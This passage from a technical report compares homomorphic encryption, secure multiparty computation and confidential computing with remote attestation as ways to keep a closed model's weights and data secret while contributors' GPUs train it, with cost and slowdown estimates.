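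Zhang and colleagues' system, Felid, uses the same basic model design but arranges numbers in ciphertexts more efficiently. It interleaves several examples in each ciphertext, which reduces the number of rotations, and it evaluates some nonlinear functions as part of bootstrapping. A batch of 16 examples took 650.6 seconds on one Nvidia H200, including 407 seconds of bootstrapping.

Zhang and colleagues report that Felid is eight times as fast as Rho and colleagues' algorithm when both run in the same software library, PhantomFHE. Rho and colleagues originally reported 61 seconds per example, using a proprietary library that bootstraps about 3.5 to 8 times faster on an older and cheaper chip. Felid takes 41 seconds, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Its algorithms might do much better in the proprietary library, but nobody has reported that test.

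Neither system would keep a closed model secret from contributors, because both are designed to protect a customer's data from a company that owns the model and runs the server. In decentralized training, the contributor would run the server, so it would hold the frozen weights in readable form. Rho and colleagues state that their method does not address the theft of model weights. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which the base model is public and the customer keeps the LoRA correction on its own machine.

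These methods could still help a developer build a secret correction on top of an openly available model, but they don't help with pretraining a closed model, where every weight is secret.

### Encrypting the weights as well

*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) comes much closer to what such a developer needs. The system keeps the training examples, labels, weights, intermediate results, gradients and optimizer state encrypted. The key owner encrypts everything at the start and decrypts the finished model, and the server does all the training in between without the key owner's help.

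The network in the main experiment classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, with the images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. It has 196 inputs, 32 hidden units, 16 outputs and 6,784 weights. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 2,967 seconds on one RTX 4090. The trained network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, against 90.41% for an identical network trained without encryption. This is a single run, but it suggests that encryption errors need not spoil training over 1,000 updates.

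Mihara stores each weight matrix by its diagonals, so the server can transpose it using only rotations, without using up any levels. The server bootstrapped four times per update. Over 100 timed updates, bootstrapping took about 1.9 of the 2.7 seconds per update.

The design also avoids functions that polynomials approximate poorly. The hidden units compute z² + z, the loss is squared error instead of the usual softmax-based loss, and the optimizer uses momentum, which needs no division by encrypted values. Mihara did not test transformers. A developer training one would have to add attention, normalization and probably an adaptive optimizer, all with encrypted weights. The developer would also need a way to look up token vectors in an encrypted table that changes during training. Rho and colleagues avoided encrypted lookups by leaving the table unencrypted and fixed.

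Contributors to a run like Mihara's would still learn part of the training recipe. The architecture, dimensions, batch schedule and hyperparameters are public because they determine which operations the server performs. The data is much better protected than in an ordinary pool, because contributors would see neither the text nor readable updates from which they could reconstruct it.

Encryption does not show whether a contributor did the work correctly. Mihara assumes a server that follows the protocol and only tries to learn secrets, but contributors in an open pool may not follow it. Tests like Gauntlet's, which check whether an update lowers the loss, need unencrypted values, so the developer would have to decrypt updates and run the tests itself. It would also have to keep what it decrypts away from contributors. Mihara warns against exposing decrypted checkpoints and predictions in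 server logs.

If every site used the same encryption key, combining their updates would be comparatively easy, because averaging takes only additions and a multiplication by a public constant. However, the updates would be much larger than Covenant-72B's. Its sites each sent about 2 gigabytes per round because they kept only the largest values, and finding those means comparing numbers, which CKKS does badly. Even with almost no levels left, a ciphertext takes about 30 bytes per number, so a full update for 72 billion weights would be around 2 terabytes. Sending that much would otherwise be a serious problem, but the computing would be so slow that contributors would have plenty of time to do it.

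The developer could avoid bootstrapping by decrypting the weights between updates, encrypting them afresh and sending them back. Mihara also tested this on a slightly different network. The server's part of each update took only 0.17 seconds on the GPU, but the whole update took 9 seconds because of the key owner's work and the transfers. For a large model, the developer would have to process every weight at every update, which defeats much of the purpose of using other people's computers. (Secure multiparty computation, which splits values among several parties, has cheaper arithmetic but relies even more heavily on communication.)

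### From 6,784 weights to 72 billion

Mihara's run gives a rough measure of how fast fully encrypted training is. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per training example, ten passes over 4,800 images took

6 × 6,784 × 48,000 ≈ 2 billion operations

That is about 0.66 million operations a second over 2,967 seconds. An RTX 4090 can do around 10¹⁴ operations a second in ordinary training arithmetic, so encryption slowed training by a factor of about 150 million.

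Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. At Mihara's rate, a million RTX 4090s would take 23,000 years.

This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The network is too small to use the hardware well with or without encryption, and an ordinary run of that size would perform far fewer than 10¹⁴ operations a second. A data-center chip with better software would also be faster. But a large transformer has many more layers and harder functions, so it would need far more bootstrapping. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps for a single 128-token prompt.

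For Felid, the same calculation assumes 14 million weights in the two layers and four operations per weight per token, because frozen weights need no gradients of their own. For Llama3-8B, it assumes two operations per weight per token, because inference has no backward pass. The slowdown column is based on ordinary speeds of 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for the B200, 4 × 10¹⁴ for the H200 and 10¹⁴ for the RTX 4090.

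| Measured task | Chip | Weights | Encrypted operations per second | Approximate slowdown | Time for Covenant-72B's compute on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B inference (Jayashankar and colleagues) | B200 | Readable | 8.5 × 10⁹ | 70,000 | 2 years |
| Felid fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | H200 | Readable, except the LoRA correction | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 2 million | 80 years |
| MNIST training (Mihara) | RTX 4090 | Encrypted | 6.6 × 10⁵ | 150 million | 23,000 years |

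The slowdown for Llama3-8B is larger here than the 12,000-fold slowdown measured directly, because a long training run would keep a B200 running without encryption busy, while a short prompt does not.

The Llama3-8B figure is the most favorable of the three, but it leaves out what makes training hard. If encrypting the weights slowed the whole computation by the factor of 4.6 that Rho and colleagues measured, the total slowdown would be about 300,000-fold. That still excludes the optimizer and the extra bootstrapping, so it probably understates the slowdown for training a large closed model with current methods. At the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for a site with eight B200s, the chips for an ordinary run of Covenant-72B's size cost around $1.4 million. A 300,000-fold slowdown would raise that to about $400 billion.

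Memory is also a problem. Llama3-8B's unencrypted weights took up 112 terabytes in the form that CKKS needs, before Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to under one terabyte by exploiting repeated values. Encrypted weights can't be compressed this way because they look random and have no repeated values. Packed as tightly as possible, 72 billion encrypted weights would take between 2 and 50 terabytes, depending on how many levels they had left, compared with 0.14 terabytes unencrypted. The optimizer state would add more.

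A small closed model is a more realistic target. A thousand H200s running for a year at Felid's rate could do about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under the common guideline of 20 training tokens per weight, this would be enough to train a model with about 200 million weights, similar in size to the smaller GPT-2 models from 2019. This estimate is optimistic because Felid's rate depends on readable weights.

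### How much faster software and chips could help

Encrypted computing has become much faster, and part of the remaining slowdown comes from immature software. Mihara's training code ran 49 times faster on a GPU than on a desktop processor, but one bootstrap still took 473 milliseconds. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 14.5 milliseconds on a single B200 and 7.5 on eight. Their settings differ from Mihara's, but a 33-fold difference suggests the software could be much faster. Much of their advantage came from a compiler that automatically merges thousands of small operations into larger ones that use more of the chip's capacity.

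AI chips are not designed for the arithmetic that homomorphic encryption uses. Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *FHECore* that encryption needs exact remainders of large whole numbers, while the fastest units on recent GPUs work on numbers of 4 to 16 bits. Programmers can split large numbers into small pieces, but recombining the pieces takes time. *FHECore* proposes adding a special unit to the GPU. In simulations, this unit made complete encrypted programs about twice as fast and enlarged the chip by 2.4%.

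Intel says that Heracles, its dedicated encryption chip, performs seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server CPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. These figures are for individual operations rather than a training run, and GPUs are already much faster than CPUs at this work. If the CPU in Intel's comparison is about as fast as the one in Mihara's test, Heracles would be roughly 20 to 110 times faster than Mihara's GPU code, and well-written GPU software may already provide much of that gain.

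Jayashankar and colleagues offer a better comparison, between eight B200s and several published designs for encryption chips. The best design was 4.4 times faster in simulation, but nobody had measured its performance on a finished chip. They also note that such designs cannot run a model like Llama3-8B because it does not fit in the chips' memory.

If all of these gains carried over to training, bootstrapping 33 times faster and chips 4.4 times faster would cut Mihara's slowdown from 150 million to about 1 million. The more hopeful estimate of 300,000 already includes the better software, so only the faster chips would lower it, to about 70,000. Reaching a slowdown of 10, which would still be expensive, would take a further gain of between 7,000 and 100,000 times, equivalent to four to six successive eightfold improvements like Felid's.

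## Splitting the computation among parties with secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) hides a number by splitting it among several parties, each of which holds a share that looks random. The parties compute on their shares and exchange messages as they go. Only someone who has all the shares can read the result. A developer could split its weights and training text between two contributors, and neither could read the model alone.

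MPC is much faster than homomorphic encryption on a fast network, because arithmetic on shares is close to ordinary arithmetic. But the parties must exchange enormous amounts of data, and they can reconstruct the model if they combine their shares.

### Adding and multiplying shares

In additive secret sharing, the shares of a number add up to that number. Suppose the developer works modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and wants to hide the weight 7. It gives party A a random number, say 62, and gives party B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Neither party learns anything about the weight from its own share, since any weight from 0 to 99 is still possible. Real systems use larger numbers. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works modulo 2⁶⁴ and multiplies each decimal number by 2¹⁶ before rounding it to a whole number.

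Addition needs no communication. If the parties also hold 81 and 24 as shares of the number 5, A adds 62 and 81 to get 43, and B adds 45 and 24 to get 69. Their results sum to 112, which leaves 12, the correct answer. Multiplying a secret by a public number needs no communication either, because each party multiplies its own share by that number.

Multiplying two secret numbers x and y takes a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the computation, a third party called the dealer picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and gives A and B shares of all three. This set of numbers is a Beaver triple. The parties then work out and reveal to each other

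d = x − a and e = y − b

This tells them nothing about x or y, because a and b are random and nobody uses them again. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Both parties now know d and e, so each can compute its share of the sum alone. With x = 7, y = 5, a = 30 and b = 12, the other values modulo 100 are c = 60, d = 77 and e = 93. The four terms c, db, ea and de are then 60, 24, 90 and 61. They add up to 235, which is 35 modulo 100, equal to xy.

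Each multiplication takes one round of messages, and the parties can do many multiplications in the same round. The method also works for whole matrices, where the traffic depends on the size of the matrices rather than the number of multiplications inside them, so large matrix products have comparatively low overhead in MPC.

For every product of two secret matrices in the run, however, the dealer has to multiply two random matrices of the same size. A developer that acted as dealer while others trained its closed model would therefore do about as much matrix arithmetic as if it trained the model itself. It could give the job to a contributor, but that contributor would know a and b, and could read the secrets with the help of just one of the other parties. A and B can also produce the triples between themselves with other cryptographic methods, which take more resources.

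### Why nonlinear functions take so many messages

A party can't tell whether a secret number is negative by looking at its own share. To find out, the parties convert their shares into shares of the number's binary digits and evaluate a circuit of logic gates on them. According to *SecP-Tuning* (2025), one such comparison takes seven rounds of messages and 3,456 bits of communication for 64-bit numbers.

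Softmax needs many of these steps. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven stages of pairwise comparisons. CrypTen, the software library behind several of these systems, then approximates the exponential with eight successive squarings and the division with ten repetitions of a formula containing two multiplications. By these counts, one softmax takes roughly 90 rounds. The parties can compute thousands of softmaxes in the same 90 rounds, but they must compute a transformer's layers one after another. For Xie and colleagues, a training step covering eight layers takes about 1,200 rounds before the optimizer starts.

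Rounding can also cause errors. A product of two numbers with 16 binary places has 32, so each party cuts the extra digits off its own share. Occasionally this makes the result wrong by about 2³². Xie and colleagues found such errors in about 10% of training steps on sentences averaging 17 tokens and in half of the steps on reviews averaging 100 tokens. Their system detects the extremely large gradients these errors produce and skips the step. A pretraining step involves vastly more multiplications, so almost every step would probably contain an error. The parties would then need an exact rounding method, which adds communication to every product.

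Function secret sharing replaces most of the messages with material that the dealer prepares in advance. The dealer picks a random mask r for the input x and splits the function f into two keys, f₁ and f₂, such that

f₁(x + r) + f₂(x + r) = f(x)

The parties reveal the masked value x + r to each other, and each evaluates its own key on that value. After this one exchange, they hold shares of f(x), and neither has learned r or x.

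Each key works only once, because two inputs with the same mask would reveal the difference between them. The keys are also large. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) needed about 17 gigabytes of keys to run BERT-Base on a single 128-token input, while the model's 110 million weights take up about 0.2 gigabytes. In a test with a small image classifier on a slow link, throughput fell from about 6 images a second to 0.4 once the stored keys ran out.

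### What happens if the parties collude

Anyone who obtains both shares of every weight can add them to recover the model. Two-party protocols therefore assume that the parties do not collude, and those that use a dealer also assume that the dealer colludes with neither party.

This assumption is reasonable when each party has its own secret to protect in the computation. In Xie and colleagues' setting, one party owns the training examples and the other owns the weights being trained, so neither would gain by handing over its shares. Contributors to a pool have no secrets of their own to protect, because everything they hold belongs to the developer. The developer could rule out collusion by keeping one of the two shares itself, but it would then need as much computing power as the contributor, because each party does all the arithmetic on its own shares.

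In an open pool, one person can also register several nodes. Suppose the developer divides 100 nodes at random into 50 pairs, each with its own sharing of the model. If an attacker runs ten of the nodes, the chance that they control both nodes in at least one pair is 39%. If the developer redraws the pairs ten times because contributors come and go, the chance that this happens at least once rises above 99%. Ten nodes would cost the attacker $500 an hour if each cost $50 an hour, as a Covenant-72B site did.

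Larger groups are safer, but each added party repeats the arithmetic and increases the traffic. If the developer splits the weights among five parties so that all five shares are needed to recover them, an attacker with a tenth of a large pool controls all five parties in only about one group in 100,000. An attacker with half the pool still controls all five in one group in 32.

Groups also have to merge their updates. The easy way is for all the first parties to average their shares with one another, and for all the second parties to do the same. Everyone on a side then holds the same share, so an attacker can get a matching pair of shares by compromising any one node on each side. To prevent this, the developer would have to merge the updates itself and hand out fresh shares every round.

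Contributors who don't know each other could still sell their shares to the same buyer. The developer could not detect the copying, just as with ordinary weights.

Like Mihara's system, most of these protocols also assume that the parties follow the rules. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a party that breaks the rules can corrupt the model or extract private training data with practically no risk of detection. Some protocols withstand rule-breaking, but they need more computation and communication, and they don't stop parties from sharing what they hold.

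Sander and Eisenbarth (2025), in *SILENZIO*, consider it hard to guarantee that servers won't collude, particularly when they are in the same organization or jurisdiction. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about servers in the same building, and therefore treat long-distance links as the realistic case. Independent parties are likely to be far apart, and MPC is slowest over long distances.

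### What researchers have trained

The largest MPC training experiments on language models are fine-tuning runs with a few dozen examples. The experiments in the first three rows below all used 32 sentences from film reviews and 3-gigabit-per-second links with a 0.8-millisecond round trip. RoBERTa-large is a language model from 2019 with 355 million weights.

| Experiment | What the parties trained | Weights they could read | Time | Traffic |
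|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeilTune (Xie and colleagues) | LoRA adapter for RoBERTa-large, about 131,000 weights | All except the adapter | 2.5 hours | 3.9 terabytes |
| *SecP-Tuning*, main method | 50 vectors placed before the text; RoBERTa-large itself stays fixed | None | 8.8 hours | 14.2 terabytes |
| *SecP-Tuning*, comparison run | All of RoBERTa-large | None | 65.9 hours | 67.4 terabytes |
| PriFFT (You and colleagues) | Final layers of BERT-large | All except the final layers | 1 second per batch of 64 | 87 megabytes per batch |

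Only the comparison run, which updates every weight in secret, resembles what a developer of a closed model needs. *SecP-Tuning* breaks down the cost of one such training step with 512-token inputs:

| Stage | Seconds | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 216 | 260 |
| Backward pass | 555 | 691 |
| Optimizer | 21 | 19 |

The stages add up to 792 seconds, but the published total is 652. The times also look too short for the traffic. A 3-gigabit link would need more than 21 minutes to carry 970 gigabytes, even with half going in each direction at once. The proportions may be more reliable than the totals, with the backward pass accounting for about 70% of both time and traffic.

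The main method avoids the backward pass. The data owner tries different vectors, sends shares of the input to two servers, and adjusts the vectors based on the answers. The method never changes the model's weights, so it can't train a new model.

Xie and colleagues kept the backward pass but greatly reduced its traffic by reusing values saved from the forward pass. It added only about a seventh to the forward pass's traffic. Their adapter was 86.4% accurate on the film reviews, against 86.7% with ordinary training. Over a slower link, at 200 megabits a second with a 40-millisecond round trip, the run took 27.7 hours instead of 2.5. Round-trip delays accounted for less than a minute of each 11-minute step, so the main limit was the volume of data. A closed model would need still more traffic, because VeilTune's base weights are public and multiplying by them takes no communication.

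Revealing intermediate results would reduce the traffic, and several earlier protocols do this. Xie and colleagues showed that this lets the data owner copy the adapter. When a protocol revealed the model's internal representations of one batch of 32 examples, the data owner could build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. When the protocol revealed only the output scores and the batch included some extra public sentences, the copy still agreed on at least 94% of test inputs on the same task.

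*PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is faster because it trains so little of the model in secret. The clients hold most of the model in readable form. It used function secret sharing between a server and its clients, on a link of 2.5 gigabits a second with a 0.21-millisecond round trip. The fastest version, shown in the table, was 3.5 percentage points less accurate on film reviews than ordinary training.

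Sander and Eisenbarth trained whole networks using homomorphic encryption on a single server, which avoids the non-collusion assumption. Their networks had between 144 and 1,080 weights. From the time for one batch on each network, they projected that complete runs would take 19 to 185 hours on ordinary server processors. These projections overstate the time needed to train without the assumption, since Mihara trained 6,784 weights in under an hour in an encrypted run on a GPU.

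### MPC and homomorphic encryption over long-distance links

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same hardware, Nvidia A6000 processors. They ran both MPC parties on one machine and calculated the network delay from the number of rounds and the amount of data. The table gives their results for BERT-Base with 128-token inputs and a 70-millisecond round trip, converted to seconds per input. The function secret sharing figures include the time to make and deliver the keys.

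| Link speed | Inputs | MPC with conversion to binary digits | MPC with function secret sharing | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 megabytes a second | One at a time | 243 | 301 | 149 |
| 70 megabytes a second | Batches of 128 | 59 | about 330 | 149 |
| 1 gigabyte a second | One at a time | 187 | 55 | 149 |
| 1 gigabyte a second | Batches of 128 | 7 | 24 | 149 |
| 50 gigabytes a second | Batches of 128 | 4 | 6 | 149 |

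The homomorphic figure is an estimate because the largest layers did not fit in the processor's memory. It also assumes the weights are readable, so the comparison probably understates MPC's advantage for a closed model.

Training uses large batches, so the batch figures matter more. MPC with conversion to binary digits is about 20 times faster than homomorphic encryption over a link of 1 gigabyte a second, but only 2.5 times faster at 70 megabytes a second. Even that slowest link is about nine times as fast as a typical home upload connection.

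These tests cover inference only, and training would be at least as slow. An A6000 can do around 5 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second. Batched MPC is about 16,000 times slower than that on the 1-gigabyte link and 130,000 times slower on the 70-megabyte link, and it occupies two machines. A training step also takes several times as long as a forward pass, nearly four times in *SecP-Tuning*'s breakdown.

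Most of the cost is data transfer, which Huang and colleagues assumed to be two cents per gigabyte. At that price, delivering the function secret sharing keys for one BERT-Base input would cost about 34 cents. Their timings imply that the method using conversion to binary digits sends about 4 gigabytes per input, which would cost 8 cents plus the rental of two machines. Homomorphic encryption would cost about 15 cents in processor time. A faster link saves time but doesn't reduce the transfer charge.

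Better chips cannot shorten the time a signal takes to cross an ocean. Huang and colleagues expect computing to improve faster than long-distance networks, and this would favor homomorphic encryption.

### Where MPC is practical

MPC can already train a small private adapter for an openly available model if a few identified parties have a fast connection and good reasons not to collude. The traffic for Xie and colleagues' film-review adapter would cost about $80 at two cents a gigabyte. One pass over 10,000 sentences of that length would take about five hours at the same speed. A company could use MPC to adapt such a model to a hospital's records without showing the hospital the adapter or seeing the records.

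Pretraining a large closed model with MPC is far from practical. Excluding the optimizer, VeilTune moves about 42 megabytes of data per training token for a model with eight layers of 1,024 dimensions each. Most of this traffic comes from nonlinear functions and grows with the number of layers and their width. A model of Covenant-72B's size, with around 80 layers and 8,000 dimensions, would need roughly 3.3 gigabytes per token. A site training Covenant-72B sent about 2 gigabytes in an entire 20-minute round. Low-communication training doesn't help, because it reduces the messages between sites, while MPC requires messages within every training step.

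The optimizer would add to this. VeilTune's version of the Adam optimizer exchanges about 25 kilobytes per weight at each update. With 72 billion weights, each update would exchange 1.8 petabytes, which would take more than five months over a one-gigabit link. A developer could instead use plain momentum, which needs only additions and multiplications by public numbers, but might get a worse model.

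Training on Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens this way would cost about $70 billion in data transfer, even without any optimizer traffic. That is less than the $400 billion estimated for homomorphic encryption, but far more than the roughly $1.4 million that the processors for an ordinary run cost. The contributors could also combine their shares at the end and keep the model.

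## Confidential computing and remote attestation on contributor-owned GPUs

Confidential computing avoids the huge slowdowns of homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation because the chips inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) compute on unencrypted data. But the secrecy depends on the chips working as intended, so the developer has to trust the chipmakers.

Several companies already use NVIDIA's confidential computing to run closed models on hardware they don't own, but the prominent examples serve finished models. Training a closed model on contributors' machines would need the same components, plus a way to keep updates private as the machines share them.

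### How the CPU and GPU protect a model

On the CPU, the training program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read their memory, but Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the CPU gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts everything it writes to that machine's memory, so an owner who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

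Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. Once the owner switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, a firewall stops the rest of the computer from reading a protected region that can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. The firewall also hides nearly all of the control registers, the small storage locations through which a computer operates the GPU. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on two H100s. About 8% returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042, or 0.02%, did in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not publish what those 1,042 registers do, and the researchers urged the company to explain why these registers need to stay readable.

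The H100 stores model weights unencrypted in its own memory and protects them by blocking every route to that memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes these workloads as memory-encrypted, but on the H100 that is true only of the CPU's memory. The H100's memory chips share a package with the GPU's processor, so reading them directly would require opening the package and probing the connections inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack as impractical. The same reasoning does not apply to the RTX PRO 6000, another GPU with a confidential mode, because its memory chips sit separately on the circuit board.

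The weights also have to travel between the CPU and the GPU over a connection that the owner could tap. When the system starts, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU firmware agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine and the GPU can't access each other's protected memory, so they exchange data through an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. To load a weight matrix, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in the buffer. The GPU copies out the encrypted matrix, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Both sides count the messages, so a replayed message fails the check.

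*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster method for the newer Blackwell generation. If the CPU is compatible, the connection itself encrypts the traffic, so the bounce buffer is unnecessary.

Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what the chip is doing, and limits the server's remote-management processor to basic health information. But Gu and colleagues could still see the headers of some messages, and large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones. An owner could probably estimate a model's size from memory use and network traffic, much as on an ordinary machine.

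### Links between GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs at each site. At 16 bytes per weight, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can train a model of at most 5 billion weights, and eight H100s can train one of at most 40 billion. The GPUs in a server constantly exchange weights, activations and gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine and encrypts only the traffic between the GPUs and the CPU. Anyone who managed to tap the NVLink connections could read parts of the model.

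Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* attributes this to dedicated hardware that encrypts at close to full link speed. Software support came later. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580.65.06 list the B200, a Blackwell GPU, only for single-GPU use. A forum user later reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with a newer driver, and NVIDIA now lists that configuration as supported.

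The next generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. With 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, one rack could hold the training state of a model with about 1.3 trillion weights, though few volunteers will own such a rack.

### How a contributor would join a closed run

Suppose a contributor with eight B200s wants to join a training run like Covenant-72B, but with secret weights. The developer could adapt the procedure in NVIDIA's zero-trust design, which releases a finished model to a machine only after checking the machine.

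The developer first builds a virtual machine image containing an operating system, drivers and a program that will fetch the training code. It removes remote login and anything else that would let the owner in. It then calculates a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and records it as approved. Finally, it encrypts the weights and the training text and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a server that gives out keys according to the developer's rules.

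1. The contributor turns on TDX or SEV-SNP in the server's BIOS settings, switches all eight GPUs to confidential mode and resets them. Each GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. The contributor then starts the developer's virtual machine.
2. The CPU measures the virtual machine by hashing its contents as they load. If the contributor has added a login account or changed the program, the hash will be different.
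3. An attestation agent, a small program in the virtual machine, contacts the key broker and receives a random number. The agent asks the CPU for a quote, a signed statement that contains the hash, the CPU's firmware version and security settings, the random number, and a public key the agent has just created. The random number proves that the quote is new.
4. The agent collects a signed report from each GPU, with 64 records that describe its firmware and settings. The GPU's signing key traces back to a unique identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip when making it.
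5. The broker passes this evidence to an attestation service. The service checks the signatures against the root certificates of NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, and asks the manufacturers whether they have revoked any certificates. It also compares the measurements with the developer's approved hash and the manufacturers' reference values.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key so that only this agent can read it. The virtual machine downloads the training code, the weights and the text, decrypts them in protected memory and starts training.
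7. At the end of each round, the virtual machine encrypts its update before sending it out. The other approved virtual machines can decrypt the update, but their owners cannot.
8. If researchers later break a chip or a firmware version, the developer removes it from the approved list, and its manufacturer can revoke the certificates. The broker then refuses to give new keys to the affected machines.

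The GPU reports are only as reliable as the CPU quote, because software in the virtual machine collects the reports and the quote is the developer's evidence that this software is genuine. The attestation service also uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.

NVIDIA's design does not cover storage or network connections between applications, so the developer has to build its own encryption for updates. This should take little computing time, since a modern CPU could encrypt one of Covenant-72B's 2-gigabyte updates in about a second. The virtual machine would also have to encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to the owner's disk.

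NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a machine that passes keeps its key until it shuts down, even if it is later revoked. A developer could instead issue a new key every round and require fresh evidence each time. With 20 sites and 20-minute rounds, the broker would handle about 60 requests an hour. A revoked machine would then miss all later updates, but its owner could keep any weights already extracted, which late in a run would be nearly as good as the finished model.

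Attestation also shows the developer which program each contributor is running. To skip work or send a poisoned update, a contributor would have to break the hardware protection or find a flaw in the approved program. Tests of each update, like Gauntlet's, would still be a useful backup, and the developer could run them in a TEE too.

The training recipe and training text get the same protection as the weights, because NVIDIA's design downloads and unpacks programs inside the virtual machine. The contributor needs to see only the generic software that boots first.

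### Whom the developer has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the contributor's operating system, hypervisor or administrators. Instead it has to trust these parties:

- Intel or AMD, for the design of the CPU, its firmware and the keys that sign its quotes
- NVIDIA, for the GPU and its firmware, the closed parts of its software, the reference measurements and the list of revoked certificates
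- the factories and suppliers that make the chips and install their keys
- whoever runs the attestation service and the key broker
- the authors of all the other software in the virtual machine, including Linux and the machine-learning libraries
- its own staff who build and approve the image

The developer can take over some of these jobs. In the example from NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix supplies both the attestation service and the key manager, but the model's owner sets the rules for releasing the key. A developer could also run both services itself, though it would still depend on the manufacturers for certificates and reference values.

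NVIDIA's part of the system is hard for outsiders to check. Gu and colleagues found that the system's only open-source component was the GPU kernel module, a piece of the driver. They had to piece together the rest from patents, presentations and experiments, which did not always agree. In NVIDIA's patents, for example, one of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation report, while in a presentation a different one does, though this makes no difference to a user.

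A developer that trains in its own data center also trusts NVIDIA, but an attacker has to get into the building or the network to exploit a flaw in a chip there. In a pool, a contributor who wants to exploit such a flaw already has the chip.

The most common risk is probably a bug in the developer's own software. Attestation proves that a machine is running the approved program, but it doesn't check that program for bugs. If a training client passed every check, then crashed and saved an unencrypted copy of its memory to disk, the machine's owner could read the weights. Training code is large and changes often, and the developer would have to review each new version before approving its hash. *Reference Implementations* makes the model's owner responsible for securing the software image.

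Contributors also take a risk because they run a program they cannot inspect. The virtual machine limits what the program can do to the rest of their computer, and they can shut it down at any time. Shutting it down would slow the training run but would not reveal the weights.

The developer also has to assume that no contributor will successfully attack the hardware physically. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design protects against basic physical attacks, such as recording traffic between the CPU and GPU, but not against sophisticated ones.

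### Which hardware qualifies

NVIDIA has a system for running confidential programs in containers, a standard way to package software. The system's *Supported Platforms* lists a few server GPUs, and its *Release Notes* add the B300.

| Hardware | Confidential mode | GPUs per virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | Unencrypted |
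| B200, B300 | Yes | One, or up to eight | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | One | None |
| GeForce gaming cards and desktop workstation cards | Not listed | | |
| DGX Spark desktop computer | No | | |

The DGX Spark has a Blackwell GPU but does not support confidential computing, according to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, so not every recent NVIDIA chip is suitable. The RTX PRO 6000 is the cheapest option that supports it. It is limited to one GPU per virtual machine and has 96 gigabytes of memory, so it could train a model of at most 6 billion weights or hold part of a larger one.

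On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Both are data-center machines.

The rest of the server must also be compatible. *Supported Platforms* lists two generations each of AMD EPYC and Intel Xeon processors, with Ubuntu 25.10 as the operating system. Lenovo Press reports successful tests with a newer EPYC generation, so the list is incomplete. The owner has to change BIOS settings and install a tested combination of GPU firmware and driver. Some of these updates can't be reversed. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, an owner who installs version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper servers can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode, so a contributor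 can't lend four protected GPUs and use the other four normally.

A contributor who rents machines may not have this much control, because someone renting an ordinary virtual machine cannot change the BIOS or the GPU's mode. They would need to rent a whole physical server or use a cloud company's confidential computing service. Sina names Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale among the companies that support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

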